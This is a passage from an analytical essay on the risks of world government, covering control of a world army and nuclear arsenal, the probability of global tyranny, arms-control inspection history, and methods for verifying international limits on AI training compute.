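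Marshall doubted that such an army would hold together. Supporters often mentioned the French Foreign Legion as a model, but most of its officers were French, it operated in French, and many of its foreign recruits hoped to earn French nationality. Even so, it had persistent trouble with desertion. In 1961 the French government had to disband paratroop battalions because they were disobedient and might mutiny. The Austro-Hungarian army, which gave Einstein the idea of stationing regiments away from home, broke apart along national lines in 1918.

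An army whose soldiers felt more loyal to it than to any country would avoid that problem, but its commanders could take power themselves. Sohn proposed to guard against this by giving command to a committee of five or seven people, preferably all from small countries. Marshall replied that Sohn had offered no evidence that committees can command armies. Schelling left the matter open, but suggested that distrustful politicians might appoint several generals to rule on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. Such an army would be less able to stage a coup, but also less able to stop a region from rearming quickly.

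### Who would hold its nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make all these problems harder. If a world government had none, a region that secretly built a few could dictate to everyone else. If it had some, whoever controlled them might do the same.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and an organizer of the American bomb project, tried to solve this in a private note from May 1944 that Musto describes. He proposed that an international commission keep an arsenal in Canada, protected by an air force and 10,000 men. If any country tried to seize the arsenal, the guards would bomb that country, even if it was Canada or the United States. By October 1945 he was much less sure. He warned that the small group in charge might be "captured by some ideology or some leader", and he wanted it to have only enough bombs to destroy a few cities.

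The following month Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed a United Nations air force with 25 atomic bombs, five at each of five bases around the world. No nationality could supply more than a fifth of its personnel. All production of bombs would then stop. Stassen considered a complete ban reckless because it would reward any small country that broke it. George Fielding Eliot, a retired general, answered that the plan would put everyone's lives in the hands of about 5,000 men.

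The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea of giving atomic bombs to a United Nations force in January 1946. They thought countries would struggle to agree on a single custodian, while dividing the bombs among several would give each of them "ready-made surprise weapons". They also objected that a Security Council veto could stop the force from acting. Full unification would remove the veto, but a world government would still have to choose where to keep the weapons and where the people handling them would come from. At the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, the Soviet Union wanted to forbid nuclear weapons even to a world force, since it expected the West to dominate any force that had them. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, wanted to leave the question open in case someone had hidden a few bombs.

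A world army could still be less dangerous than the present arrangement. Stassen's force would have had 25 bombs, whereas nine countries now have about 12,000 nuclear warheads. A rebel region would also have to build its arsenal from nothing. A war between the region and the world army could be horrific and still kill far fewer people than a nuclear war today. But a small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Stassen thought that striking all five bases at once would be practically impossible. Schelling was more cautious about small numbers of weapons in general, and argued that whether an arms limit makes war less likely depends little on whether it means more weapons or fewer. Bloomfield wrote that some contributors to the 1963 issue expected nuclear deterrence and frequent crises to continue in a disarmed world much as before.

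A force strong enough to avoid all these weaknesses would make rebellion hopeless, but it would also leave the world government with nobody to fear. Somin, in a Cato Institute essay, credits much of the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to governments' fear of retaliation. A world government with the only nuclear weapons would have no such fear, and a tyrannical one could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. Somin adds that dictators who have used chemical weapons against their own people had to worry at least a little about foreign intervention, which a world government would not face.

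### One point of failure

Bostrom warns that world government would put all the eggs in one basket, partly because it would remove the restraint, refuge and example that other countries provide. Bostrom adds that useful inventions from elsewhere may eventually reach a badly run country. Under a bad world government, there would be no other countries to provide any of these benefits. Bostrom suggests that a good world government could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within its borders, though a later government could abolish them.

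Thalidomide shows how separate authorities can contain a mistake. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and dozens of countries allowed it. In the United States, the government reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of its safety and never approved it. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few were American. A single world regulator might have employed someone like Kelsey, or it might have allowed the drug everywhere, as West Germany did within its borders.

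But separate authorities are safer only if the damage from a mistake stays within the country that makes it. Suppose that ten governments each have an independent 2 per cent chance of making some fatal error. If the error ruins only the country responsible, the chance that all ten are ruined is practically zero, whereas a single world government with the same failure rate has a 2 per cent chance of ruining everybody. If one country's error is enough to destroy the rest, as it might be with an engineered virus, the chance that at least one of the ten makes it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, while the single government's chance is still 2 per cent. This comparison assumes that a world government would be as careful as a national one, even though it would have no foreign experts to criticise it and no other country's results to learn from.

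### How likely a world tyranny is

One country's dictatorship usually leaves others free, so political failure is more like thalidomide than the virus. Somin expects a world government to be especially prone to political failure because constitutional limits tend to give way in a crisis, voters would know even less about world affairs than they do about their own countries, and much of humanity has little experience of democracy. If a world democracy had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he says, the chance over a century would be 37 per cent.

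Somin's 37 per cent is the chance that democracy survives, not the chance of dictatorship. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance that democracy lasts a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that it falls at some point is about 63 per cent. For the chance of dictatorship to be 37 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.46 per cent.

The correction makes Somin's example more alarming, but the 1 per cent was only an illustration. The long-run danger also depends heavily on how the risk changes over time. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every twenty years as people got used to the new institutions, the chance of dictatorship within a century would be about 25 per cent. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that very poor democracies had lasted only about eight years on average, while no democracy with an average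 income above Argentina's in 1975 had ever collapsed. Average world income is probably above that level now, which somewhat weakens Somin's argument. But a few richer democracies have failed since, and a world state would be more unequal than almost any country.

Whether a dictatorship could end matters even more. If democracy has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, and a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance of giving way to democracy, the chance that the world is under a dictatorship after a century is about 32 per cent. If dictatorship could never end, the chance would be 63 per cent and still rising. Somin argues that recovery would be unusually hard under a world government, because there would be no foreign armies like those that defeated Nazi Germany, and no freer countries like those whose example helped to bring down communism in eastern Europe. Bostrom thinks that surveillance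 and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The estimate comes from his chapter on totalitarianism in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he quotes in a 2008 post on Econlib. Caplan admits that the number involves guesswork. It also allows for the chance that the world never unites, so it does not measure the risk that unification would bring.

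Caplan's chapter puts the probability of a totalitarian world government that lasts a millennium at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. Unification itself would not account for all of this difference, because a single country could also result from a totalitarian power conquering the others, and a world republic founded by consent should be safer than that. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the 25 per cent comes to slightly less than 3 per cent a century. This is far below the 63 per cent in Somin's example, mainly because Caplan counts only totalitarian governments that last a millennium. Somin's own guess for global totalitarianism of any length, if a world government existed, was "far less than 50 percent" over the next century or two.

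Caplan concludes that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat. How much tyranny risk would be too much depends on how much other risk unification removes, and Caplan sees unusually little other risk. In the same post he writes that, of all the catastrophes in the book, including AI and nanotechnology, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks AI or engineered pandemics are serious dangers has more to gain from unification than he does. Nuclear war, which he does take seriously, comes largely from the rivalry between states that unification is meant to end.

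## Whether states can detect cheating

A world government would add less safety if states can already catch one another cheating. A surprise breakout from a treaty is dangerous mainly because other states don't expect it, and states could in principle prevent one by letting inspectors go anywhere. They have seldom agreed to this. The best available explanation is that inspectors learn too much about the states they inspect. This also suggests where a world government would do better.

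### How much detection a deal needs

Countries spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals do not agree to arm less and keep the same balance of power more cheaply. They find that fear of secret cheating, the usual answer, is only part of the explanation. Although a government cannot easily prove that its intentions are good, it can let its rival verify that it is not building missiles.

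In their model, two states divide a prize in every period. State B can secretly work on a new weapon, which would let it demand a larger share. State A can attack or arm in response, both of which are costly, or it can offer B a better share in return for restraint. Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A has only its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

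The table explains the symbols and gives two sets of invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's work produces the weapon | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one period's work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| S | What the two sides together save by having a deal | 2 | 1 |
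| W − V | B's prospects with the weapon (W), less its prospects if A catches and punishes it (V) | 10 | 12 |
| τ | Chance per period that A detects work that has not yet succeeded | At least 0.27 | At least 0.87 |

The inequality above is a simplified form of the requirement that complying be worth at least as much to B as cheating. If B complies, its future under the deal is worth at most V + S, because A would prefer no deal to offering more. If B cheats, it loses k now. In the next period, it has W if the weapon works, which has probability λ, and V if the work fails and A notices, which has probability (1 − λ)τ. If the work fails and A doesn't notice, B still has V + S.

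The prize is worth 1 per period, or 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in all. In the easier case, the temptation to cheat is −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.65. The left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so A needs at least a 27 per cent chance of detection in each period. In the harder case, the temptation is 0.84, and the left-hand side is only 0.095 + 0.855τ because B has less to lose. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 87 per cent. Satellites might well give A a 27 per cent chance of detecting a large missile programme, but few intelligence services could expect an 87 per cent chance of detecting work in an ordinary-looking factory.

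These levels deter cheating, but a state that cheated anyway might succeed. At the 27 per cent threshold, a state that kept working unless A caught it would finish the weapon about 29 per cent of the time. It holds back only because it judges that the gamble is not worth it, so a government that overrates its own secrecy might still cheat. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a few to make little difference, but a high rate would make deals harder to keep, since A would sometimes punish an honest state.

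### What else inspectors learn

Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also find out where B's air defences are weak or which of its officers are disloyal. A might then prefer to attack. So a deal with inspections has to meet the detection requirement, with slightly different values for the punishments, and also a security requirement:

1 + δQ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Q is what A could expect to get from a war or an arms race, given what the inspectors have told it. The terms after Q are what B could expect to get from expelling the inspectors and starting work on the weapon. The 1 is the value of the present period, which the two sides have already divided. If the left-hand side exceeds the value of the whole prize, A and B cannot both do better by keeping the deal.

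In the easier case, suppose that B could expect 15 with the weapon and 5 without it, and that A could expect 13 from a war today. The security requirement then holds as long as Q is no more than about 14.3, so inspections can improve A's prospects by about a tenth before the deal becomes impossible.

Whether that leaves room for a deal depends on how much A learns from the inspections. Suppose A's own intelligence gives it a 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and each further 10 percentage points shifts 0.3 of the value of a war from B to A. A deal is then possible if inspections raise the chance of detection to between about 30 and 54 per cent. The minimum is a little above 27 per cent because A can now demand a larger share, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating. But if each 10 points shifts 1 instead of 0.3, A's prospects in a war reach the limit when the chance of detection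 is only 23 per cent. No deal is possible, because weaker inspections would not deter B and stronger ones would tempt A to go to war.

This trade-off between transparency and security is most severe for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors have to search more places. It also depends on what else a state keeps there. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning the material into bombs, they would have to search many military bases for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

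The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close inspection of reactors and centrifuge plants but no regular monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a stricter deal, because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. They add that imperfect inspection may be enough.

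They also conclude that if inspectors could learn whether B was cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This depends on their assumption that A can react before B has made much progress. In the harder case, if W − V were 14 instead of 12, even certain detection would not deter B, because B would still have a one-in-ten chance of finishing the weapon before A could react. A ban on earlier, slower steps might solve that problem.

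### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations over arms races that accounted for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected years later. American officials therefore had good reason to want inspectors to see everything. But Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, were also where he lived, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguards. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their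 visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing visits to the palaces and the security office, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. This is doubtful, because inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces and found no stockpiles, and the United States still invaded four months later. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so he had some reason to think that being honest with inspectors would not keep him in power.

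Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one soon. Aircraft were harder to limit, since factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers.

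France insisted on inspections for land and air forces, mainly to watch Germany. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want anyone to know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so. So the trade-off can arise even when the secret is a weakness and the state most likely to be alarmed is an ally.

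Close inspection of armies was at least technically possible. Allied officers supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the supervision worked. But Germany had lost a war and could not refuse it. Germany also evaded the limits by going abroad, and from the mid-1920s it trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited what each could monitor on its own. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants either. By the time the two governments signed the SALT I agreements in 1972, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the missiles themselves.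 The agreements therefore limited launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. Coe and Vaynman note in an online appendix to their paper that the Soviet Union, which resisted inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s, accepted them in 1959 in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

Some of the refusals are weaker evidence than they look. The appendix acknowledges that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe for their own country, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and look bad. Governments may also avoid a deal for reasons unrelated to inspections. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), by the political scientist Alex Weisiger, argues that a Russian official who wanted a new nuclear treaty today would face colleagues who preferred to save it as a bargaining chip for talks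 on Ukraine. The model doesn't include states that hold out for leverage on other issues.

### Inspected missiles and uninspected germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss if they moved at night, so each side needed inspectors on the ground.

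American negotiators at first wanted inspections at any time and place. As a treaty came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and advanced radar. Some called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

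Engineers helped rescue the treaty by designing equipment that revealed very little. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. The Americans built an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure the second stage inside its closed canister, so their inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without learning its other technical details. Soviet officials remained wary and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

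Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff argued against inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because foreigners would see how disorganised they were. The political members outvoted him. According to Coe and Vaynman, these members had come to think the army was mostly hiding its own incompetence, and that revealing it would be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched, and inspections continued for another ten years.

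In the same period the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme became by far the largest that any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

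The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose institutes did some real civilian research as cover. At one virus institute with 4,200 staff, only about 30 were cleared to know the work was for offensive weapons.

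Foreign governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and nobody had the right to go and check. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect, when the director of one of the main weapons laboratories defected to Britain.

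Detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia then agreed to let the Americans and British visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators demanded access to American military laboratories overseas in return, and the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia's three main military laboratories for this work were still closed to outsiders.

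Without inspectors, a state that complied also could not prove it. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but American agencies briefly used a double agent to persuade the Soviets that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg doubts that the deception affected Soviet decisions. Still, Soviet military scientists were told by their superiors that the Americans were doing the same work, and they had no way to find out that this was false.

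The contrast between missiles and germs exaggerates what inspectors can do, because the two differ in more than inspection. A missile is large and comes from one of a few factories, and a scanner can identify it by its size. Inspectors have no such test for biological equipment, because the same equipment makes vaccines. With free access, they would probably have exposed a programme as big as the Soviet one, which had stockpiles and lines for filling bomblets. They would have been much less likely to find one laboratory with a dozen scientists, which might be enough to engineer a virus. Inspectors may also have more to look for in future. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures should also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture.

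### Why agreements appear when they do

Coe and Vaynman's model shows when a deal is possible, but rivals can go decades without making one. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when one country's domestic politics is unsettled.

A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50 per cent, the government still has no reason to trust the rival, but a deal has a fair chance of working and may be worth trying with intrusive inspections as protection. Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the "hedging" path, two states have got along well enough without a written agreement. If one becomes less predictable, the other may want a formal promise and some light reporting in case the good relations do not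 last.

Vaynman (2014), the dissertation from which the book grew, tested this on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes. In the main example, the INF Treaty, American officials could not agree on whether Gorbachev really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 elections.

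This gives some hope for treaties between countries that distrust each other deeply, as the United States and China do now. But the evidence is about whether governments sign agreements, and governments may not keep the agreements they sign. One of Vaynman's cases is the Lahore Declaration of February 1999. In it, India and Pakistan promised to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but by May their soldiers were fighting at Kargil.

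Governments that agree to inspections can later end them for political reasons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and the treaty expired early in 2026, as CSIS notes. The chance of detecting cheating under strong treaties would therefore vary over time, and might be lowest when relations were worst and cheating was most likely.

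### What a world government's inspectors could see

A world government could inspect without anyone's consent. It would also have much less need to keep inspections from exposing a region's military secrets, because its forces could already defeat any region and knowing where the bases were would hardly improve its chances. A region also could not move forbidden work abroad, as Germany did at Lipetsk.

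These advantages matter most where the trade-off now rules out a deal, especially for biological weapons and other things a state could make in small, ordinary-looking buildings. They matter much less for missile silos or large enrichment plants, which states can already monitor by satellite or check at the gate. AI data centres probably fall in between. Even inspectors with a right to enter every building on Earth would need to know which ones to search.

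People would still have reasons to fear inspectors. Saddam feared them mainly because he thought they would help other Iraqis overthrow him. A regional government could have the same worry if its political opponents controlled the world government. Inspectors searching its offices for evidence of a hidden laboratory might also find its election plans, or enough evidence of corruption to imprison the governor. The regional government could not lawfully turn them away, but it could deliberately lose records, warn suspects and bribe officials.

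A world government could reduce this fear by limiting what its inspectors were allowed to report, much as the INF scanner limited what the Americans could see. Coe and Vaynman suggest that treaties could do something similar by having a neutral third party inspect and disclose only whether a state was complying. They add that this works only if both sides trust the inspectors, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows how easily that trust can be lost.

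A government can also fail to see what its own agencies are doing. The Soviet Union had full legal authority over all its biological laboratories, yet Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied about the weapons programme to the Politburo and to Gorbachev, who knew that it existed. Yeltsin apparently thought he could abolish the programme by decree, but the officials who had run it stayed in their jobs. A world government would probably keep its own laboratories to study dangerous pathogens and prepare defences against them. Their staff would have the skills, materials and excuse to do forbidden work, and the inspectors might be their own colleagues.

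Defectors would also have no other country to flee to. The scientist who exposed the Soviet programme fled to Britain, and Saddam's son-in-law fled to Jordan. Both were beyond their own governments' control there, and officials were eager to hear what they knew. Under a world dictatorship, a scientist who learned of a secret weapons programme would have nobody safe to tell. In a world republic, independent courts, a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers could provide much of the same safety and give the scientist someone to tell.

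## Whether limits on AI can be verified

American inspectors at the gate of a Soviet missile factory could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring it. Nobody has a comparable test for AI. A data centre used to train a forbidden system contains the same chips as one used to answer customers' questions, and the finished system is only a very large file. But training the most capable systems still takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Most plans for verifying an AI agreement therefore begin by locating these chips.

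### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit the chips a country holds, the size of the systems it trains, how it uses them, or the research behind them.

| Limit on | Example of a rule | Evidence of a breach | Why inspectors might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners must register every large cluster | Factory and sales records, electricity use, the chips themselves | Small clusters fit in ordinary buildings |
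| Training | No run above a set number of operations | Weeks of heavy traffic between chips, activity logs, saved copies of the model | The same chips also do permitted work |
| Deployment | No release until a model passes certain tests | Test results, and the service itself if it is public | A government can use a model secretly, or submit a different one for testing |
| Research | No work on methods that lead towards superintelligence | Papers, computer code, small experiments, what staff say | A few people can do it with little equipment |

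The items further down the table leave less evidence. A large cluster needs a building and a power supply, but a better training method may need only a few people who understand it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. The first is to check what a country declares about the activity in its large data centres. Inspectors test whether the declared code and data produced the model, and whether the model has the declared properties. The second job is to check that the country has left nothing out. Inspectors account for all the computing time of the chips in known data centres, and look for data centres or scattered collections of chips that the country never declared.

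A lower limit requires this accounting to be more exact. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, achieves in training. Ten thousand of them would do about 10^25 operations in a month. If inspectors could not explain a tenth of the chips' time that month, the missing 10^24 operations would be enough to train a system at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under a limit of 10^26, a gap of that size would have to recur every month for about eight years to hide a violation.

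### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of doing these jobs, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. They call the six "layers" because each should keep working if another fails.

The most informative equipment would be inside the chips. Some AI chips can already certify which software they have loaded and encrypt their work so that the owner of the building cannot read it. With further development, a chip could keep a protected log of its activity, which inspectors could compare with the declared work without seeing the model. But a government would have to trust the company that designed the chip, and for the most advanced chips, China would have to trust an American company. Countries might also have to replace older chips that lack the right protections.

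Another layer of verification is a network tap, a device on the cables between chips. When thousands of chips train one system, they exchange data constantly. A tap could copy this traffic, and a secure computer could compare it with what the data centre has declared. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need new hardware around each chip.

Inspectors could also use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a site has done in total. They would then repeat parts of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides guard. If the results match, and the declared work adds up to the estimated total, no time is left over for a secret run.

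The layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Governments have used all of these before and could start using them with little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. At the Soviet virus institute described earlier, very few staff knew what the work was for. As AI systems take over more of the research, AI projects may need fewer informed people, which would weaken all three layers.

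The equipment is much less ready. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably evade it until researchers make substantial progress on many problems. Researchers still need good ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, to show from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, and to predict how much power a given job should use. Data centres would also need tamper-proof enclosures.

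If each of the six layers had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, together they would expose it about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The three that rely on people would expose it 66 per cent of the time, which would satisfy Coe and Vaynman's condition in the easier of the two earlier cases but not in the harder one. The 30 per cent figure is invented, however, and the three layers that rely on people would probably often fail together, since a small and loyal team can defeat all of them. At worst, the three would be no more likely to expose a violation than one alone.

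### What could start now

Governments that lack verification equipment can partly make up for it by letting inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one system across several sites, and also because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

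A less intrusive method would check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers at known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. The method therefore can't be used until chips are harder to tamper with than they are now.

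Scher and Thiergart think an especially promising way to prevent large training runs is to divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer questions, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes. But to train one large model together, they would have to exchange corrections to its weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, that is about 200 gigabytes each time. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

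Slowing the connections between groups of chips works better for enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one, because 128 H100s could do 10^24 operations on their own in less than eight months. This method would also become less effective if training over slow connections improved.

To enforce rules on deployment, inspectors must also know that the model they test is the one a country is using. A protected area inside a chip could run the test and confirm that the two models match, without exposing the model or the test. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-funded state. Without such a tool, inspectors would depend largely on developers' reports on their own systems, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

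In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although one design for a secure processor to sit beside existing chips might take less than two years to develop and test. Two years later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, still write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing. They group them into three approaches:

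- **Oversight-based verification.** Audits and inspections are the familiar examples. Governments could begin them as soon as they agreed on access, but they still need better tests for dangerous abilities.
- **Proof-based verification.** An outsider checks technical evidence instead of taking a developer's word. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Proving that an entire large training run followed the rules is much harder, and is still a research problem.
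- **Infrastructure-based verification.** The evidence comes from chips and data centres. Inspectors could count chips and meter electricity today, while most of the taps and secure processors would have to come later.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives a more hopeful estimate. It concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, countries could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems reasonable for very large clusters, but verification quickly gets harder as the limit is lowered to cover smaller ones.

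### The most demanding design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would be the hardest to verify with these methods, because it combines a very low limit on training with a ban on some kinds of research. It would let people keep using current AI systems that are safe, but it would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s fit in a single cabinet.

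The threshold is so low because even a modest number of hidden chips could carry out a banned training run. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to do the 10^24 operations at which the draft's ban on training begins, but a thousand would need only a month and could sit in an ordinary warehouse with a supply of one or two megawatts. Satellites would be little help in finding it, so inspectors would have to trace the chips from the factory. That works for new chips, but companies have already sold millions of powerful ones, and some have changed hands several times or been smuggled across borders.

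The research ban covers work that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as better ways of training across scattered chips. Inspectors cannot measure research, so the ban would depend on national laws and on the three layers that rely on people. Governments would have to be willing to prosecute their own scientists for developing an idea. They would also have to keep track of scientists, as in the inspection scheme that Barnard and colleagues rejected in 1946. This would be harder in AI because many of the relevant people can work from home.

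Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that the agreement would be strict enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Advances in efficiency matter most.

### How a compute limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations to train today, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

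C / gᵗ

With g at 6, the same capability needs one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years. A system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 2.8 × 10^24. After just over two and a half years, it would fall below the draft agreement's limit of 10^24, and a country could train it without breaking the rule on training.

Fixed limits on training compute already miss some of the best models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some more capable than any earlier model, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's frontier AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would exclude most of those models. The limit of 10^27 in Forethought's plan for a joint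 AI project would cover even fewer.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If outside experts misjudge the compute behind well-known American models, a foreign intelligence service may be no more accurate about secret ones.

A treaty council could lower the limit every year to keep up, but a limit that started at 10^24 would be down to 2.8 × 10^22 after two years. The sixteen hidden H100s that needed five years to exceed the original limit could exceed the new one in about seven weeks, so inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters.

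The research ban is meant to keep the limit useful for longer. If it cut the growth in efficiency from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would still take more than 10^24 for over eleven years. The limit on training might also slow efficiency growth, because developers cannot easily find out what works on large systems without training some. Nobody has tried such a ban, so both effects are guesses. The ban would also have to slow research done by AI systems, which can run many small experiments without a large staff.

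Developers can also improve a model after its main training by letting it practise on problems or giving it more computing time for each answer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that agreements may eventually have to cover both. This would be harder to check, because a model that is practising spends much of its time producing text, as it does when serving customers.

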